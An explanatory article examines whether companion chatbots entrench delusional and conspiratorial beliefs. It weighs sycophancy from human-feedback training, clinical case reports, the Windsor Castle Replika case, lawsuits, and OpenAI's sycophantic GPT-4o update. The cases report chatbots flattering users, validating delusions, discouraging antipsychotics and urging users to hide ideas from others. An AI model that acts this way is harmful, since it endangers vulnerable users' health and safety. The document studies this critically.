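# Do emotionally supportive companion chatbots entrench conspiratorial and delusional beliefs?

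## The question and its terms

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to mainly for company, affection or emotional support. Some are dedicated apps such as Replika, which gives each user an artificial friend or partner. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT that people use in the same way. Some users describe their conspiracy theories or delusions to these programs, and in a number of reported cases the chatbot has agreed. The question is whether such conversations entrench the beliefs, which means making them more firmly held, more elaborate, harder to correct or more likely to lead to action. It is also unclear whether emotional support contributes to any entrenchment, or only the agreement that often comes with it.

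Specialists disagree about how worried to be. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who raised the concern in 2023, said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he is "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that his opinion matters little until someone tests it. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Boston hospital, recalled in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he read the news reports and expected a wave of patients that never came. Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which more Americans said that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said they help. Yet a program that people like and trust might also be good at talking them out of a false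 belief.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. The model uses the conversation so far to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Nothing in this process checks the reply against the facts. As Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, the output can therefore seem empathic or authoritative without real comprehension. The text that the model continues also includes the user's own messages, so someone who has written forty messages about being under surveillance has supplied much of the material for the next reply.

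Developers then train the model further through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare alternative replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. Raters reward clear and useful answers, but they also tend to like agreement, so the training also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attribute sycophancy to this training, as does Østergaard. Some models are more sycophantic than others, and developers can train against it.

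Dedicated companion apps use the same kind of model and add a character. The user typically chooses a name and a personality, the app stores details from earlier conversations, and the character's messages express affection, sometimes romantic. Companies design general assistants for tasks such as writing and programming, but memory and voice features have made them more like companion apps, and a user can ask ChatGPT to play a girlfriend. Many of the best-known accounts of delusions involve ChatGPT, so a definition of "companion" that covered only dedicated apps would leave them out.

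Many Americans now use general assistants in this way. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. The 27% includes people who ask for advice on important life issues or rehearse a difficult conversation, so it is much larger than the share with an attachment, meaning a lasting emotional bond to a particular chatbot. The detailed answers come from an online YouGov survey of 1,000 such users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*).

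### Delusion, psychosis and conspiracy belief

The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is a broader term. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that clinicians usually look for four kinds of psychotic symptom: delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there), disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech. Schizophrenia is one of several disorders that produce psychotic symptoms.

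A conspiracy belief is the belief that a powerful group is secretly behind some event or condition. Such beliefs are common among healthy people, and some are true. For example, officials in the Nixon administration conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary.

Girgis distinguishes delusions from unusual ideas by how certain the person is. On the clinical scale he describes, which runs from 0 to 6, a score of 1 or 2 is typical of the general population, 3 to 5 marks an "attenuated" idea that causes problems, and 6 is a full delusion. He puts the line for a delusion at 100% certainty, because a person who is 99% sure still has some doubt to work with. He regards a delusion as irreversible, in the sense that medication can control it but the risk of relapse remains. The manual's definition has no numerical cut-off and depends instead on whether the person keeps the belief despite contrary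 evidence. Certainty alone cannot make a belief a delusion, because people are completely certain of many ordinary truths. But Girgis's scale does allow for harm short of a delusion. For example, a chatbot could do harm by raising someone's certainty from 20% to 30%, even if no psychiatrist would diagnose the result.

The boundary between conspiracy beliefs and delusions can blur. A man who thinks the moon landing was faked holds a conspiracy belief that many others share and that has nothing to do with him personally. If pressed, he would probably admit some doubt. The DSM-5 glossary's definition of delusion excludes beliefs that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept. But suppose he comes to think NASA has bugged his flat because of what he knows. This belief is about him, nobody else shares it, and a psychiatrist would want to know more.

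Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise the case of a patient who believed that a dead brother was speaking through ChatGPT. Several religions teach that the living can reach the dead, and bereaved people often sense the presence of someone they have lost, so the content of this belief is not enough to establish whether it is a delusion. A clinician would ask whether the patient can consider that the program might be imitating the brother, and whether the patient has other symptoms.

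The hardest case to classify may be the user who thinks he has discovered new physics. He may just be mistaken, as amateurs and professionals often are, and occasionally such a person is right. Psychiatrists also use the term "overvalued idea" for a belief that takes over someone's life but is less fixed than a delusion. The classification depends largely on how he responds when a physicist shows him an error. If he concludes that physicists are suppressing his work, he now holds a conspiracy theory that protects his grandiose belief.

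Outside the clinic, writers use "delusion" more loosely. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) applies it to beliefs and self-narratives that lack grounding in reality, whether or not a clinician would diagnose anything. "Delusional spiral" is used in this looser sense for a long exchange in which a user, who may or may not be psychotic, and a chatbot build up an increasingly implausible belief together. The difference matters when interpreting evidence. If an experiment shifts healthy volunteers' views on a conspiracy theory, those views were open to change, whereas a clinical delusion by definition resists such change.

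### Acknowledgement and endorsement

Emotional support means replies that express care for the user and attend to the user's feelings. It does not require agreement. If a user writes that the neighbours are poisoning his water, a chatbot can reply that this sounds frightening and that it must be hard to sleep, without saying whether the poisoning is real. If it tells him he is right to suspect them, it endorses the belief. It can also endorse the belief implicitly, for example by drafting a letter to the neighbours that treats the poisoning as fact.

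Warmth and agreement are mixed in real conversations. Tong and colleagues cite a case in which a user wanted revenge and the chatbot replied "You should be angry", followed shortly by "You're not wrong". The first reply is about a feeling, but "should" implies that somebody wronged the user. To learn how warmth affects belief, researchers therefore have to vary it separately from agreement.

### Starting a belief, entrenching it, or supplying its content

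A chatbot can appear in a delusion without having caused or strengthened it. People with psychosis have long believed that the radio or television was talking to them. As Torous remarks, nobody concludes from this that television makes people psychotic. He and two co-authors have proposed four roles a chatbot might play.

A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. This is the only role in which the chatbot starts the symptoms, and Torous thinks it is very rare and hard to prove from press reports. It is an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms, for instance when a patient who had been managing well stays awake at night because of a long simulated romance. It is a co-author if it develops a story with the user that moves towards risky action. Torous's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the young man who broke into the grounds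 of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had spent weeks telling his Replika companion, "Sarai", about the plan, and Osler notes that its replies affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin. Amplifying and co-authoring are both forms of entrenchment.

A delusion may also be about a chatbot without being caused by it. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness, because the chatbot supplied only the content of the belief. A transcript full of strange claims about a conscious machine could come from such a patient or from someone whose delusions the chatbot's replies had made worse, and the transcript alone may not show which.

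### The 2023 editorial and the phrase "AI psychosis"

Østergaard published his warning in August 2023, in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He based it on his own trials of chatbots and on what he later called a gut feeling. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard reasoned that users feel they are talking to someone alive while knowing that it is a machine. He argued that this cognitive dissonance could set off psychosis in people already prone to it, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases, so he invented examples, such as a user who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

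Before Østergaard published a second editorial in August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had written to him about very long chatbot sessions that turned odd ideas into firm convictions. Monthly views of his first editorial had also risen from about 100 in May to more than 1,300 in June. He now made sycophancy central to his explanation, and he called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees. The letters were a reason to do that research, but they are a weak basis for conclusions, because people who write to a psychiatrist about chatbots already suspect the chatbot, and we can't tell from their accounts what would have happened without it.

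The press began using the term "AI psychosis" in mid-2025, and psychiatrists soon objected to it. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, called "psychosis" a misnomer and suggested "AI delusional disorder" in a *Wired* article, which is quoted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to a linguists' mailing list. His colleague Hamilton Morrin explained in Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis* that the cases so far have shown only delusions. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated delusions". Under Girgis's definition, a delusion is already a psychotic symptom, so the objection is mostly about what the public will infer from the word "psychosis".

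The objection about cause is more serious. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026) that the phrase implies that AI directly causes the psychosis. One of his patients with bipolar disorder takes many showers when a manic episode is coming on, and heavy chatbot use might likewise be an early sign of psychosis. It might also worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it on sooner. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Tong and colleagues defend "AI-induced psychosis" as more precise about origins, but they also say that "induced" is not meant causally, which is hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning.

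Torous complains that people now apply the label to any case involving AI, which obscures those for whom a chatbot may really have been the trigger. Tong and colleagues concede that reports probably mix several conditions, including a primary psychotic illness with AI as its theme, psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, mood disorders with psychotic features, and overvalued ideas that fall short of psychosis. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) doubts that there is a new disorder, since delusions have always drawn on the media of their time, but it grants that, unlike chatbots, books and films do not reply.

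Some writers defend the phrase "AI psychosis." Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it only as a description, and Futurism's *Chatbot on the Brain* credits it with raising the alarm while research was scarce. That is a fair point about 2025, but "AI-associated psychosis" is the safer term for weighing evidence because it refers to psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use and leaves the cause open.

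### Two opposed arguments

The case for concern, the reinforcement argument, has three premises:

- **(R1)** Chatbots endorse users' false beliefs.
- **(R2)** Endorsement raises conviction.
- **(R3)** Emotional support strengthens one or both of these steps.

If R1 and R2 hold, sycophantic chatbots entrench false beliefs, but so would a search engine that agreed with its users and offered no emotional support. Companionship is part of the problem only if R3 holds. R3 could be true because models trained to be warm endorse users' beliefs more often, or because users give more weight to endorsement from something that seems to care about them.

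Psychological theories of delusion leave R3 open. Tong and colleagues draw on work by the psychologists Daniel Freeman and Philippa Garety, who hold that persecutory delusions arise when anxious people explain their anxiety by imagining a persecutor, and that isolation keeps such beliefs going by cutting people off from ordinary explanations. A companion that replaces friends and confirms the threat would make both problems worse, while one that calms the user and offers an ordinary explanation might ease them.

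That possibility leads to the correction argument. It concerns debunking, the attempt to lower someone's belief in a false claim by answering it, and rapport, the user's sense of being understood, liked and respected by the chatbot:

- **(D1)** Talking with a chatbot can lower false belief.
- **(D2)** Rapport helps it to do so.
- **(D3)** Companions in real use would apply that rapport to correction.

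D1 and D2 concern what a chatbot can do, and researchers can test them by instructing a chatbot to debunk a belief. D3 concerns commercial products whose training rewards agreement and whose users have not asked to be corrected, so it could be false even if D1 and D2 are true.

Arguments R3 and D2 could both be true if rapport makes people more receptive to whatever a chatbot tells them. The outcome would then depend on whether the chatbot endorses or corrects the user's beliefs. If rapport has no effect on belief, D2 would be wrong, and R3 would hold only if warmer chatbots also endorse those beliefs more.

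## Clinical case reports and platform incidents

Case reports are good evidence on R1, the premise that chatbots endorse false beliefs, because a psychiatrist who obtains the chat log can read the replies. But they are poor evidence on R2, the premise that endorsement raises conviction, because nobody can observe how the same patient's beliefs would have developed without the chatbot. Knowing when the belief began helps a little, since a chatbot cannot have started a belief the patient already held, though it may have strengthened it. The medical history also matters, because sleep loss, recreational drugs and prescribed stimulants can each bring on psychosis by themselves.

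### Delusions that began during heavy chatbot use

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman whom psychiatrists in San Francisco treated after she came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant, but she had never been psychotic or manic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Along with everyday questions, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

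She stayed up another night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions, and she went home after seven days.

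Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. By then OpenAI had moved her to GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept badly again because of air travel. The delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same drug as before.

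Pierre and colleagues think the log from the first episode shows that ChatGPT helped the delusion form rather than merely featuring in it. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they accept makes a coincidental role more plausible. Both times, the patient was short of sleep, taking a stimulant and using ChatGPT heavily, so neither episode separates their effects. The relapse does suggest that she could become deluded about her brother without much endorsement from ChatGPT.

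A 13-year-old girl in London had a more serious underlying illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a racing heart, a slight fever and grandiose delusions. She believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

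Doctors admitted the girl to a children's ward and tested her extensively for physical disease, but found none. Aquilina nonetheless thinks she probably had a viral illness, and she had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. An antipsychotic, a short course of sedatives and three weeks of intensive treatment at home cleared the manic symptoms. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

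That diagnosis makes it hard to argue that the chatbot caused her illness, because bipolar disorder often first appears in adolescence. The chatbot may still have hastened the episode, both by endorsing her beliefs and by keeping her awake. The girl later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it because "it was like a replacement friend". Lost sleep is a well-known trigger of mania, so the companionship could have done harm even if the replies had been accurate.

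The case with the fewest competing explanations involves a Danish student in his twenties, whose psychiatrists reported it in August 2026. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and his physical examination and blood tests were normal. About three months before his admission, while finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that ChatGPT knew him and began writing to it much more. Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He also thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025.

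ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them with events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. His family then took him to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. They injected him once with a sedative against his will and prescribed an antipsychotic, which he never took. He left after five days, and three weeks later he no longer had delusions. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

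His family first noticed a change in him eight weeks before the admission, which was after he had uploaded the diary. That order fits the view that the conversations preceded the mania. The student believes he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. But he was also under unusual strain. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury had stopped him exercising. Many people have a first manic episode in their twenties without any family history, and uploading 200 pages of his diary to a chatbot might have been an early symptom of the mania. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no known vulnerability, but one patient cannot establish it.

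The student's doctors nearly missed the connection to ChatGPT. He mentioned on arrival that some of his ideas had come from it, but nobody asked him more about this. He kept writing to it from the ward, and it kept confirming his ideas. His psychiatrist received the full log only months later, after the student had read a newspaper article about such delusions and contacted the journalist. If doctors at other hospitals also fail to ask about chatbot use, published cases will understate how often chatbots are involved.

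The girl and the student were manic, and Pierre and colleagues think their patient may have been too. These patients' heavy chatbot use may have been an early sign of mania, a possibility that Sarma raised. But a chatbot will answer all forty messages sent at four in the morning, while a friend would eventually go to sleep or call someone.

### When the chatbot contradicts the doctors

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at a London emergency department and whose illness had a much clearer cause. About a week earlier, he had taken a large quantity of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had then slept roughly five hours in six nights. He had no psychiatric history, but was under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent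 a few years before. He believed that his brain had been "rewired" and perfected, and that scientists should study its connection with AI.

He gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o, which began after the drug use and continued while he waited in the emergency department. ChatGPT gave some cautious advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Most of its replies were far less cautious. It wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," and suggested how to promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". A deluded person can ask about mania without doubting the delusion, so his question was poor evidence that he was well.

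The hospital prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused, telling staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he accepted the drug once on the ward. They wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His sleep and thinking improved over two weeks, and he recovered fully during a later six-week stay in a private unit. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

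Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, and say they cannot determine whether or how much the chatbot contributed. The patient's refusal of medication is better evidence that the chatbot influenced him, because he gave its advice as a reason at the time. But patients with mania often refuse medication. He also stopped taking olanzapine again in the private unit, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, so the chatbot was probably not his only reason. After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor.

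*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case involving medication, that of a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety. He entered a first-episode psychosis programme because he believed that online media contained coded messages about his "mission". Six weeks of paliperidone, an antipsychotic, helped him little. Meanwhile, he had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot that he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". A peer-support worker he trusted learned that Noah endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

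His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication. They talked with him about the harm Noah's advice had done rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. He agreed to delete the chat history, turn off the memory feature and use chatbots only for short, supervised tasks, and he joined a support group for social anxiety. His conviction weakened over about three months, and he became disappointed in Noah for "misleading" him.

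The chatbot, Noah, did not start this man's psychosis, because his heavy chatbot use came after the diagnosis. It probably harmed his treatment, although Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that he may have had other reasons for missing doses, such as not believing that he was ill. His recovery doesn't show how much effect the chatbot had either, since the injections, the support group and the reduced chatbot use all began at about the same time. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the account a "vignette" and print no transcript, so it is weaker evidence of what the chatbot wrote than the London man's log. The account does suggest how emotional support might matter, because the patient took medical advice from Noah and thought that only Noah understood him.

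### Replika and Character.AI

The best-documented case involving a dedicated companion app is that of Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the chronology. Chail first thought of killing the Queen early in 2021 and applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He searched for the royal family's Christmas plans in September and bought a weapon on 9 November. His plan was already well advanced when he joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before his arrest, and created the chatbot Sarai.

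Sarai's messages to Chail were inconsistent. He told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so. When he asked on 22 December whether he could act earlier than planned, it said that would be all right. Prosecutors also quoted it answering "that's not impossible" when he wondered how to reach the royal family. But Sarai had told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it wrote that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

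The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was lonely and immersed in fantasy but not psychotic. Two psychiatrists from Broadmoor, the secure hospital that treated him, thought he was psychotic at the time of the offence. Hilliard agreed with them that he was psychotic, and accepted that he had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the app. But Hilliard also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the psychosis, which began in September 2021 at the earliest. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody and ordered that he remain in hospital until he had received the treatment he needed.

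Torous uses this case as his example of a chatbot co-authoring a delusion, but the chronology supports a smaller role. Sarai did not originate the plan, though it may have strengthened it. Blackwood, who saw no psychosis, thought its supportive programming could have reinforced Chail's intentions, and one of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought a lonely and suicidal man would have been especially vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail's attachment to Sarai may also have helped to stop him. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, although Chail had other motives to present himself in this way.

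The best-known case against Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, is less clearly about delusion. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025) reports her allegation that the chatbots posed as a real person, a psychotherapist and an adult lover, until he no longer wanted to live outside their world. Shortly before he died, he told a *Game of Thrones* character on the app that he would "come home right now".

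If he believed that dying would take him to her, his belief resembled Chail's expectation of meeting Sarai after death. But a teenager in love can use such words without believing them literally, and Garcia's central complaint is about attachment and sexualised conversation with a child. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app had caused his death.

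### People who treated ChatGPT as a companion

Most documented cases involve general chatbots that people used as companions, but this does not mean that dedicated companion apps are safer. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, far more than any companion app, so it would account for most cases even if each of its users faced a lower risk.

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. The month before, he had asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He was upset after a break-up, but he and his mother said he had no history of illness that would explain a break with reality. ChatGPT told him he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and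 anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people, and he did. When he asked whether he would survive something plainly lethal if he believed completely, ChatGPT said he would.

Taking ketamine and suddenly stopping a sedative can both disturb a person's grip on reality, so in most case histories they would be alternative explanations to the chatbot. But ChatGPT had recommended both to Torres, so they are part of how it may have harmed him. Torres eventually accused ChatGPT of lying. It replied that it had manipulated him and had done the same to others, and it encouraged him to expose OpenAI. He believed this too, and it gave him a new role within his existing beliefs. When Hill wrote about him, he still thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI and had a mission to protect its morality.

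Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT about pi. Over three weeks in May 2025, he spent about 300 hours talking with the chatbot, which he called Lawrence, and came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to government agencies to warn them. Hill and Dylan Freedman, who read the whole conversation for the *New York Times*, found that he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times and that it had reassured him each time.

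Brooks had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the log for the newspaper, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought it significant that he had been using cannabis, which can cause psychosis, and had been eating and sleeping too little. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real at close to zero.

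Brooks was therefore open to correction, and under the DSM-5 definition his belief may not have been a full delusion. He had asked Lawrence the right question many times, but Lawrence's replies drew on a conversation full of its own earlier praise. Gemini read his summary without that history. The London man got a similar result from a second model, although he tried it only after he had recovered.

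Many users in such accounts wanted company more than information. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach in April 2025 for a sunset date with another writer, Aven, who never came. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* includes her among several ChatGPT users who described AI delusions. Small could test her belief by going to the beach, but a belief that one's discovery will transform mathematics, or that a hidden movement is operating in the markets, is rarely disproved so clearly.

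### The GPT-4o update and the model's retirement

GPT-4o was the model used in the San Francisco and London drug-related cases and by Torres and Brooks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it markedly more sycophantic. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal to the training based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. The added signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

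Users noticed within days and posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and conceded that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Before the release, some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It released the update because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

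The episode is unusually direct evidence that training can change how much a chatbot agrees with people, because the company changed the training and users saw the result within days. It explains the individual cases less well, because Torres and Brooks both began their conversations in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. That version could evidently endorse elaborate false beliefs, at least in long conversations.

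OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days. Many of them had complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked. OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over GPT-4o by then, but it did not present the decision as an admission that the model was dangerous. The protests are relevant to R3 because they show that some users had become attached to a model with a record of sycophancy, though they do not show that this attachment made the model's endorsements more convincing.

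### Lawsuits over delusions

In Connecticut in August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports the plaintiffs' allegations that, over hundreds of hours of conversation, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that there were computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that his mother was among them.

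Soelberg posted some of these conversations on social media, so the claim that ChatGPT endorsed his paranoia does not depend only on the plaintiffs' word. It is much harder to prove that the killing would not have happened without ChatGPT. Lyons herself writes of a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe", which suggests he was already vulnerable. In Torous's terms, ChatGPT would then be an amplifier, and perhaps a co-author, but not a catalyst.

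In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case while the state case continued. The state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal suit concerns whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg reasoned that a jury could answer the two questions differently, because the danger OpenAI should have foreseen might differ between them. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

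Joel Gavalas filed a similar suit against Google over Gemini in March 2026, after the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to O'Brien (2026), Gavalas alleges that Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, as part of a series of delusions that ended in Jonathan's suicide. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gavalas also alleges Gemini persuaded Jonathan that it was conscious and in love with him, that he had been chosen to free it from captivity, and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

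According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both this and the father's account could be true. Sarai told Chail on 18 December 2021 that it was "a robot through and through", but told him the next day that their love was real. A disclaimer may have little effect if the surrounding messages continue the romance. As of April 2026, Google had not yet filed an answer to the lawsuit, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026).

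Most of the claims against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists both Brooks's suit and the one by Adams's executor. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o. Coordination means that one judge will manage the preparation for trial, and is not a ruling on whether the claims are sound.

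At a hearing in July 2026, lawyers for the plaintiffs said that the proceeding's roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation may last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). That month, a California man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). He does not claim that ChatGPT started his illness, so if his chat log supports him, his lawyers will have to show only that ChatGPT made the illness worse.

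State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. Encouraging paranoia and delusions is one of many harms they allege, along with giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. This argument is close to R3, but a state could win on the advertising charge without proving that warmth had strengthened anyone's delusion.

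Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then helped her plan his murder. Helping to plan a killing would be indefensible whether or not her beliefs were true, but beliefs like these are hard to judge. Some husbands are abusive, and some hide money before a divorce. A chatbot that has only one side of the story cannot tell whether such a belief is a delusion, and if it dismissed every similar complaint, it would fail people who really are in danger.

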